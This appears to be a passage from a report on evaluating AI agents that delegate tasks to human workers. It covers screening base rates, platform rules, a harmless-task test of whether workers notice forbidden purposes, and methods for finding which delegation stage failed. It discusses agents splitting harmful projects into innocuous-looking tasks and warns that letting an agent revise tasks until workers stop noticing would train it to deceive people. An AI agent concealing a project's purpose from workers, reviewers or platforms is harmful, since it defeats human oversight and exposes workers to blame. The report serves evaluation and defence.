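A screen that catches most harmful listings and rarely flags harmless ones can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful listings are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listings are harmful, and a screen catches 90% of harmful listings and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It flags 0.9 × 10 = 9 harmful listings and 0.02 × 990 ≈ 20 harmless ones. Only about 31% of the 29 flagged listings are harmful.

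| Harmful listings per 1,000 | Harmful listings flagged | Harmless listings flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 300 | 270 | 14 | 95% |

Which row applies depends on what the platform is looking for. The 35 listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's categories are 12% of the total, and their paper cites earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved some kind of abuse. At those rates, most flags would be correct. Projects that could cause serious harm are presumably far rarer than requests for fake social-media followers, so a screen for them would be closer to the top row. A platform that succeeds in screening for spam could not assume that it would also do well at screening for these projects.

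A platform that automatically deleted all 29 flagged listings would remove 20 listings from honest delegators along with nine harmful ones. It would do better to have a person review them first. If the reviewer judges 90% of both kinds correctly, and makes mistakes unrelated to the software's, the platform would remove about eight harmful listings and two harmless ones. It would miss about two of the ten harmful listings instead of one. At five minutes a listing, reviewing all 29 would take about two and a half hours.

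Workers face the same problem when they judge a task by how odd it seems. Harmless tasks can seem odd too, such as a job JURIST describes on RentAHuman that involved finding a thirsty tree and watering it. Suppose 60% of harmful tasks and 40% of harmless ones seem odd to workers. If 1% of all tasks are harmful, an odd task has only a 1.5% chance of being harmful, so a worker who refused every odd task would lose a lot of honest work.

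### What platforms require

Platforms' rules do more to establish who is responsible for a task than to help workers find out who set it. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* covers people who access the site "by automated means", but whoever accepts it must be at least 18 and able to enter a contract for themselves or a company. An AI agent can't meet these conditions, so a person or company has to be responsible for the account. JURIST considers it unsettled whether a worker on RentAHuman contracts with the AI system's developer, the account's owner or the platform.

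Platforms that ban harmful tasks often rely on users to notice them. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bans requesting, offering or taking part in tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others. A worker who takes part in a prohibited task may therefore break the rules too, even though the delegator knows much more about its purpose. The policy asks people who feel unsafe to report the incident, and Taskrabbit can suspend accounts. But its *Global Terms of Service* disclaim any control over whether tasks are legal. KlawWorker, a small marketplace for AI agents, similarly requires agents or their operators to provide legal job descriptions.

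Identity checks tend to protect the people who pay. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* describes identity verification, more than 110 screening checks and bot detection for participants. Prolific pays researchers back double the cost of any submission its checks identify as non-human. On its homepage, RentAHuman tells clients to check a worker's verification before hiring, but gives workers no similar advice about clients. The site also screens workers by country. During registration, it told JURIST's commentator that its jobs were not available in Iran.

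Mehta and Deshkumar propose that marketplaces label AI delegators accurately, show workers whether a listing came through the website or a programmatic channel, and warn them about risky kinds of task. The channel is the easiest to provide because the platform already records it, but it doesn't reliably separate people from AI agents. It also wouldn't reveal the task's purpose, so a platform using such labels would still need to screen for harm.

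A worker sees a single task, and a marketplace sees only what the delegator posts there. The companies that provide AI models may be able to see more. If an AI agent plans a whole project with one company's model, that company could in principle compare the goal with the tasks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, includes guidelines for AI agents and describes a team that monitors use of the company's products. But a developer can't monitor a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer.

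### Testing with harmless tasks

Evaluators can measure all this without giving anyone a harmful task by replacing the harmful purpose with a harmless one that the rules of the test forbid. For example, they could hide a toy bear in one of 50 shops, with the owners' permission, and set up a small marketplace that bans any project to find it. Some projects would be ordinary shop surveys, and others would use similar visits to look for the bear. Workers could accept each task, ask about it, refuse it or report it.

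Evaluators should randomly assign projects to be run by an AI agent or a person, and to have an allowed or forbidden purpose. At the end, they can ask workers who they think set the task and whether they think it broke the rules. Comparing the answers would show whether workers treat an AI delegator as a sign of a forbidden purpose. If workers report allowed projects more often when an AI runs them, some of their apparent vigilance is distrust of AI.

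Each result should be scored both per worker and per project, because the two scores can differ greatly. Suppose each worker has a 5% chance of objecting to a task in a forbidden project and a 2% chance of objecting to one in an allowed project. If ten workers take part in each project and judge independently, at least one will object in 40% of the forbidden projects, but there will also be false alarms in 18% of the allowed ones.

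An objection also has to reach somebody who can act on it. If half of the workers who object to a forbidden project report it, the chance of at least one report falls from 40% to 22%. A developer who cites workers' vigilance as a safeguard should use the chance of a report for the whole project, counting only reports that arrive before the work is finished. Evaluators can test platform review separately by showing reviewers all the listings from one account. If reviewers recognise far more forbidden projects than individual workers do, platforms should review each account's listings together rather than one at a time.

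Evaluators could recruit workers for a test of suspicious requests through an ordinary marketplace. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment on how workers use AI advice, which hired 450 people through Upwork for a 30-minute image-sorting job that paid $10 and randomly assigned them to three conditions.

Such a test may require hiding its real subject from workers for a while. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) advises additional care when research deceives crowd workers, and the safeguards for a study of shirking apply here too. Evaluators should also pay workers who refuse a task. But if workers know in advance that they will be paid either way, they will probably refuse more often than they do in a real marketplace. The ban on looking for the bear could also make workers unusually watchful. Placing it among the site's other rules, as real platforms do, would give a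 more realistic result than announcing it at the start.

The evaluators should write the tasks beforehand and keep them fixed. If they let an AI agent revise the tasks until workers stopped noticing the forbidden purpose, the test would train the agent to deceive people.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 5% versus 2%, evaluators would need about 590 workers in each group. At $10 per worker, that would cost about $11,800 in total.

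## Finding which stage failed

A finished shop survey might record "no step" for 60 shops that do have one. The delegator may not have told the workers that a sill counts as a step. The workers may have stayed at home and typed the more common answer. Or they may have sent nothing for those shops, and the delegator filled the gaps with "no step" when it wrote the report. The wrong entries look the same in all three cases, but a clearer rule about sills would help only in the first.

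A failure caused by a bad instruction is especially easy to blame on a lazy worker. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a similar problem in software benchmarks, where an AI model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the task description was ambiguous. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly when they sorted such failures by cause (kappa 0.929), so people can tell the two causes apart when they can examine the task itself. In the survey, someone would have to take the instruction to the shop door and try to follow it.

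Good checking can hide problems with a delegator's instructions or workers. For example, one delegator's visits might produce the right answer only half of the time. It catches 70% of the wrong answers and pays for one repeat visit for each. Half of the repeats succeed, so 67.5% of its final entries are right. A second delegator checks nothing, but 67.5% of its visits succeed. Their reports are equally accurate, and only their accounts differ, because the first delegator paid $840 for 105 extra visits.

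Separate stage scores would distinguish these two delegators, but they don't show how much each weakness harms the finished job. To measure that, evaluators have to change one stage and run the job again.

### Repairing or weakening one stage at a time

*Oracle substitution* means replacing one stage with a near-perfect version, such as an expert's, to see how much the final result improves. For the shop survey, the procedure would be:

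1. Run the whole job several times with the delegator doing every stage, and score the reports against answers from trusted visitors.
2. Choose one stage and give an expert exactly the input that the delegator had at that point.
3. Put the expert's output in place of the delegator's, and let the delegator carry on from there.
4. Score the new reports in the same way. The improvement is the gain from repairing that stage.
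5. Repeat this for the other stages, and for combinations of them.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If the expert writes instructions from the user's goal instead of the delegator's task list, they will probably add an instruction for shops that display no opening hours. The reports will improve, and the evaluators will blame the delegator's instructions for a fault in its task list.

In *ablation*, evaluators instead remove or degrade one stage and see how much the final result worsens. For example, they could send workers the user's goal word for word in place of an instruction, accept every report unread, or combine the answers without resolving conflicts. This is cheaper because it needs no expert. But it measures how much the job depends on a stage, not how well the delegator performs it. If workers received no instruction, nobody would visit a shop, so the success rate would fall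 to zero however well the delegator writes instructions.

An oracle can also be too limited to reveal much. LogicStar's *CodeTaste* tests whether AI models restructure software the way human developers did. The best alignment with the developers' changes was 69.6% with detailed instructions and 7.9% when models were given only a vague area to work on. When GPT-5.2 proposed plans and an oracle picked the best one, alignment reached 20.6%. The oracle could choose only among the model's own proposals, so the low figure may mean that good plans were rare, and it doesn't show that a good plan would have helped little.

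### A worked example with two stages

In a hypothetical survey of ten shops, the visits cost $80 and the survey succeeds only if every entry is right. The task list and the integration are always adequate. The delegator's instruction is adequate half the time and its checking is adequate 70% of the time, independently. If either is inadequate, the survey fails.

| Instruction by | Checking by | Surveys that succeed |
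|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Delegator | 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% |
| Expert | Delegator | 1.0 × 0.7 = 70% |
| Delegator | Expert | 0.5 × 1.0 = 50% |
| Expert | Expert | 100% |

Repairing the instruction alone gains 35 percentage points, and repairing the checking alone gains 15. Repairing both gains 65, which is 15 points more than the two separate gains combined, because an expert checker can't rescue a survey with a bad instruction.

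The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is one way to divide the whole 65 points between the stages. It averages the gain from repairing a stage over every possible order of repairs. Repairing the instruction gains 35 points if done first and 50 if done second, an average of 42.5. Repairing the checking gains 15 points if done first and 30 if done second, an average of 22.5. The two averages add up to 65.

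For n stages, let v(S) be the success rate when experts perform the stages in the set S. The share of stage i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. With four stages there are 16 such combinations of repairs to test.

The Shapley value reasonably describes how much of the shortfall each stage accounts for, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. A developer who can improve only one stage will gain 35 or 15 points, depending on the stage, rather than the Shapley values of 42.5 or 22.5. The gains from improving one stage alone also matter more for an inability argument, because a user who supplied a good instruction would double this delegator's success rate.

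Small gains take many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs in each condition is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting the rise from 35% to 70% takes about 28 runs per condition, and detecting the rise from 35% to 50% takes about 166. The visits alone would cost about $4,500 for the first comparison and about $26,600 for the second. Showing that the extra 15 points from a joint repair are not due to chance takes about 240 runs in each of the four conditions, and those visits would cost nearly $77,000.

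Those prices are for ten shops. With the full 300-shop survey at $2,400 a run, the comparison for checking alone would cost about $797,000. Evaluators can't avoid this by treating the 300 visits in one survey as 300 runs, because all the visits share one instruction, and a bad instruction counts as one failure of instruction no matter how many visits it affects.

Testing the checking stage can be much cheaper because the visits have already happened. Evaluators can give the same reports to the delegator and the expert and compare the outcomes survey by survey. In the example, the expert succeeds on 15% of surveys where the delegator fails, and the reverse never happens. Six such differences, with none in the other direction, would be statistically significant, and about 52 surveys give an 80% chance of seeing that many. The visits would cost $4,160 instead of $26,600. The saving shrinks if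 the checker can order repeat visits, since those must be made separately for each condition.

### When one stage makes up for another

The example assumed that good checking can't rescue a bad instruction, but the delegator at the start of this section could rescue one by catching the wrong answer and paying for a repeat visit. Suppose bad instructions caused all of its wrong answers. An expert's instruction would then raise its accuracy from 67.5% to 100%, a gain of 32.5 points. An expert checker would catch every wrong answer, but half of the repeat visits would still fail, so accuracy would reach only 75%, a gain of 7.5 points. Using both the expert's instruction and the expert checker would also give 100%.

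Here the separate gains add up to 40 points, more than the 32.5 available, because a perfect instruction leaves no errors for checking to catch. The Shapley values are 28.75 points for instruction and 3.75 for checking.

However, removing this delegator's checks (ablation) would lower its accuracy from 67.5% to 50%. The checks are therefore worth keeping, although improving them would gain little. An evaluator who had run only one of the two tests could easily have guessed the other's result wrong.

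A single fault can also affect several stages, as Luna's poor memory may have done at Andon Market. An expert planner would have produced a good rota, but Luna could still have lost it. An expert checker would have made up for the missing handbook. Neither substitution would have revealed the common cause.

### Replacing the workers

Workers are not one of the delegator's stages, but evaluators can substitute them in the same way. They give the delegator's unchanged instruction to trusted people who are competent and have no reason to shirk. They also give an expert's instruction to ordinary workers. The combination of results indicates the cause, as in these invented success rates for four delegators:

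| Delegator's text, ordinary workers | Delegator's text, trusted workers | Expert's text, ordinary workers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 90% | The instruction |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | Careless, dishonest or unskilled workers |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | A vague text that careful workers can interpret |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | Both, or an earlier fault such as an impossible task |

In the third row, either repair is enough, so there is no point in arguing over whether the instruction or the workers failed. The last row needs a fourth condition that combines an expert's text with trusted workers. If that also fails, the problem is probably the task itself.

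Trusted workers must not know more about the task than ordinary ones. If the evaluators send colleagues who helped design the survey, those colleagues will photograph the sill whatever the instructions say, and a bad instruction will look like a problem with the ordinary workers. Evaluators also should not measure the value of checking while using trusted workers, because honest, competent workers leave very little for the checking stage to catch.

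τ²-Bench's no-user condition goes further by removing the other party altogether and letting the AI agent operate the phone. The survey has no equivalent, because somebody has to go to the shop.

### An image captioner repaired by people

The closest precedent for oracle substitution with human help, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), predates modern AI agents. It studied software that captioned images in three steps. A visual detector listed words for what was in the image, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the image, and a reranker chose the best caption.

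Mechanical Turk workers acted as the oracle. They corrected the detector's word list, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed each correction back into the software, ran it to the end, and had workers rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Cost of the repair |
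|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | $1,600 |

The experiment cost $1,850, including $250 to evaluate the captions, and showed that the system's designers were wrong to expect the visual detector to matter most. The most expensive repair produced the smallest gain. The average gains from the separate repairs add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing everything, but the repairs interacted strongly in particular images. For one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the caption got worse after workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the list, because the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and described a person instead.

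Correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A difference of seven images in 1,000 could be chance, but the teddy bear example shows how a real repair can make the result worse. The same could happen in the shop survey. An expert might ask for a photograph of a ruler held against the sill, which is excellent evidence, but the delegator's checker might reject every such photograph because the ruler hides part of the doorway. The final score would fall, and the evaluators could conclude that the expert wrote a worse instruction. Replacing the checker as well would show that the checker was at fault.

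Even with all three repairs, 13% of captions were unsatisfactory. One reason is that the oracle for the reranker could choose from only ten captions, and for 19.2% of the images most workers found none of the ten suitable. Experts in a delegation test will be imperfect too. In the two-stage example, an expert whose instructions work 90% of the time would raise the success rate to 63% instead of 70%, a measured gain of 28 points instead of 35. Evaluators should therefore test the expert's version separately and report the result.

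Perfect repairs may be the wrong comparison, because nobody can build them. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect repairs by applying only some of the human corrections. In the two-stage example, raising the instruction's success rate by 10 points raises overall success by 7 points, while the same improvement in checking raises it by 5. Improving the instruction is still the better choice, but its advantage is much smaller than with perfect repairs, which would gain 35 points for the instruction and 15 for checking.

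People in this experiment repaired and judged the software's output. The software did not brief them or decide whether to pay them, so the study supports the method but does not show which stage usually fails when an AI agent hires people.

### Keeping the executor fixed

Another approach is to give every delegator the same executor, so that differences in their results can't be due to the executor. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for AI research. The AI model under test plays the Researcher, which designs experiments and interprets their results but can't run code. A fixed Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and sends back a report. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

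At least two of 24 human experts attempted each of the eight tasks with the same Coder and computing budget. The best attempt on each task served as the baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Separating the roles might have distorted the scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself. Working alone, it scored 0.80 times the expert baseline, compared with 0.84 as a Researcher working through the Coder. The ratio of the Researcher score to the solo score is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. The split had no detectable effect, but the interval is wide enough that it could have raised or lowered scores substantially.

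Keeping the executor fixed isolates the delegator's work, but that work may involve several skills. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that in the strongest human runs, people first measured how much a result varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Its estimated efficiency was still above the expert baseline, so the total score alone would not have revealed this weakness in judging results. Oracle substitution within the Researcher's role, with an expert interpreting the results of experiments that the model designed, would show how much this weakness lowers the score.

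Evaluators should also be careful about what feedback they give the delegator. In the main experiment, the Researcher could see each attempt's score on a validation set. On four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline when that score was removed. The fall is not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is large enough to take seriously. It is relevant to the shop survey because an AI agent running the survey has no such score.

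TasteVal includes people as delegators but not as workers. Its AI worker, the Coder, has no expenses to save by skipping part of a task, and it is more skilled than most people an AI agent could hire for a few dollars. The equivalent for AI-to-human delegation would be a trained group of confederates who work for every delegator in turn, which would be expensive. An expert's run in TasteVal cost an average of $9,123, mostly in pay, compared with $282 for a run by Opus 5.5.

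### Finding the fault from a log

Rerunning jobs is expensive, so evaluators will want to know whether someone can find the fault by reading the record of a single run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on teams of AI models in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams. Experts labelled the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. The best automated method for identifying the responsible team member was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

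Incomplete logs explain some of this poor performance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably because the logs show what each AI model wrote but not what it received. With complete records of 220 other failures, their main method identified the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Letting it rerun parts of the job raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. When the inputs were missing, step accuracy fell to 19%.

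When people do the work, the record will always have gaps. The delegator's log contains the photograph a worker sent, but it doesn't show whether the worker read the instruction to the end or asked the shop's staff about a ramp. Evaluators can fill some gaps by interviewing workers afterwards, though a worker who shirked has a reason to lie.

The two datasets also use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose a vague instruction leads to a photograph that doesn't show the ground, and the delegator accepts it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the instruction is the decisive error because it is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the entry. Chen and colleagues blame the checker whenever an earlier mistake was still recoverable and catching it was the checker's job. Both rules are defensible, but a table of failures by stage is hard to interpret unless it states which one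 the evaluators used. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels, which avoids the choice.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures by type instead of by step. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types in three categories, and human annotators applied it consistently (kappa 0.88). The researchers used it on 1,642 records of AI teams at work. They warn that similar-looking failures can have different root causes, so a frequent label is only a clue to what needs repair. To test such clues, they changed one part at a time of ChatDev, a system in which AI models play the staff of a software company. One change raised its success rate by 9.4 points and another by 15.6. Perfect repairs would probably have produced larger gains.

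MAST's failure types come from agent teams that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies AI agents that keep their information private, which is closer to hiring a stranger. It adds failure types that MAST lacks, such as "undiscovered capability", and drops several that occur only when all the agents share one process. Neither taxonomy has a type for a worker who falsely claims to have made a visit in order to keep the fee.

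Newer datasets use failures that were created deliberately. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures with known causes. According to *ReCast*, a paper that uses the dataset, each was made by inserting an error into one step of a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Planted errors can be too easy to recognise, however. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation. It found the planted error in 95% of runs from one system and in all runs from another. GPT-4.1, which read each run in full, found it in 59% of the second system's runs. The classifier couldn't compare steps, so it must have picked up traces of how the errors were made.

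On a different dataset, a similar classifier scored 66% on planted errors, against 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% on natural errors, against 55% for GPT-4.1. A log-reading method tested only on deliberately spoiled instructions may therefore fail on instructions that AI agents write badly on their own.

Attribution scores also need to be compared with the score of a simple rule. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports how much a method improves on guessing from a step's position alone. If the instruction causes 60% of failures in the survey, always choosing the instruction is correct 60% of the time.

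Two further studies come close to the case of an AI agent directing someone. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) labels the critical error in 400 failed τ²-Bench runs, where an AI agent deals with a simulated customer. Annotators agreed very well on which step was at fault (kappa 0.91), so people can often locate the error in this kind of conversation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests a suspected step by generating it again from the same point and measuring how the outcomes change. It uses Shapley values for steps that interact, and validates the method on artificial cases with known causes. Evaluators can't replay a person's step this way, because the worker would remember what they saw the first time. They would have to send somebody new, whose skill and honesty would vary too.

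None of these log-reading studies involved human workers. People labelled the failures, but AI models did the work that failed.

Reading logs still helps evaluators decide which expensive experiments to run. Zhang and colleagues found that automated attribution works better in aggregate than on individual cases. Evaluators could have several readers examine 50 failed surveys and count how often they suspect each stage. If the readers mostly suspect instruction and checking, the evaluators could begin with the four combinations of those two stages instead of all 16.
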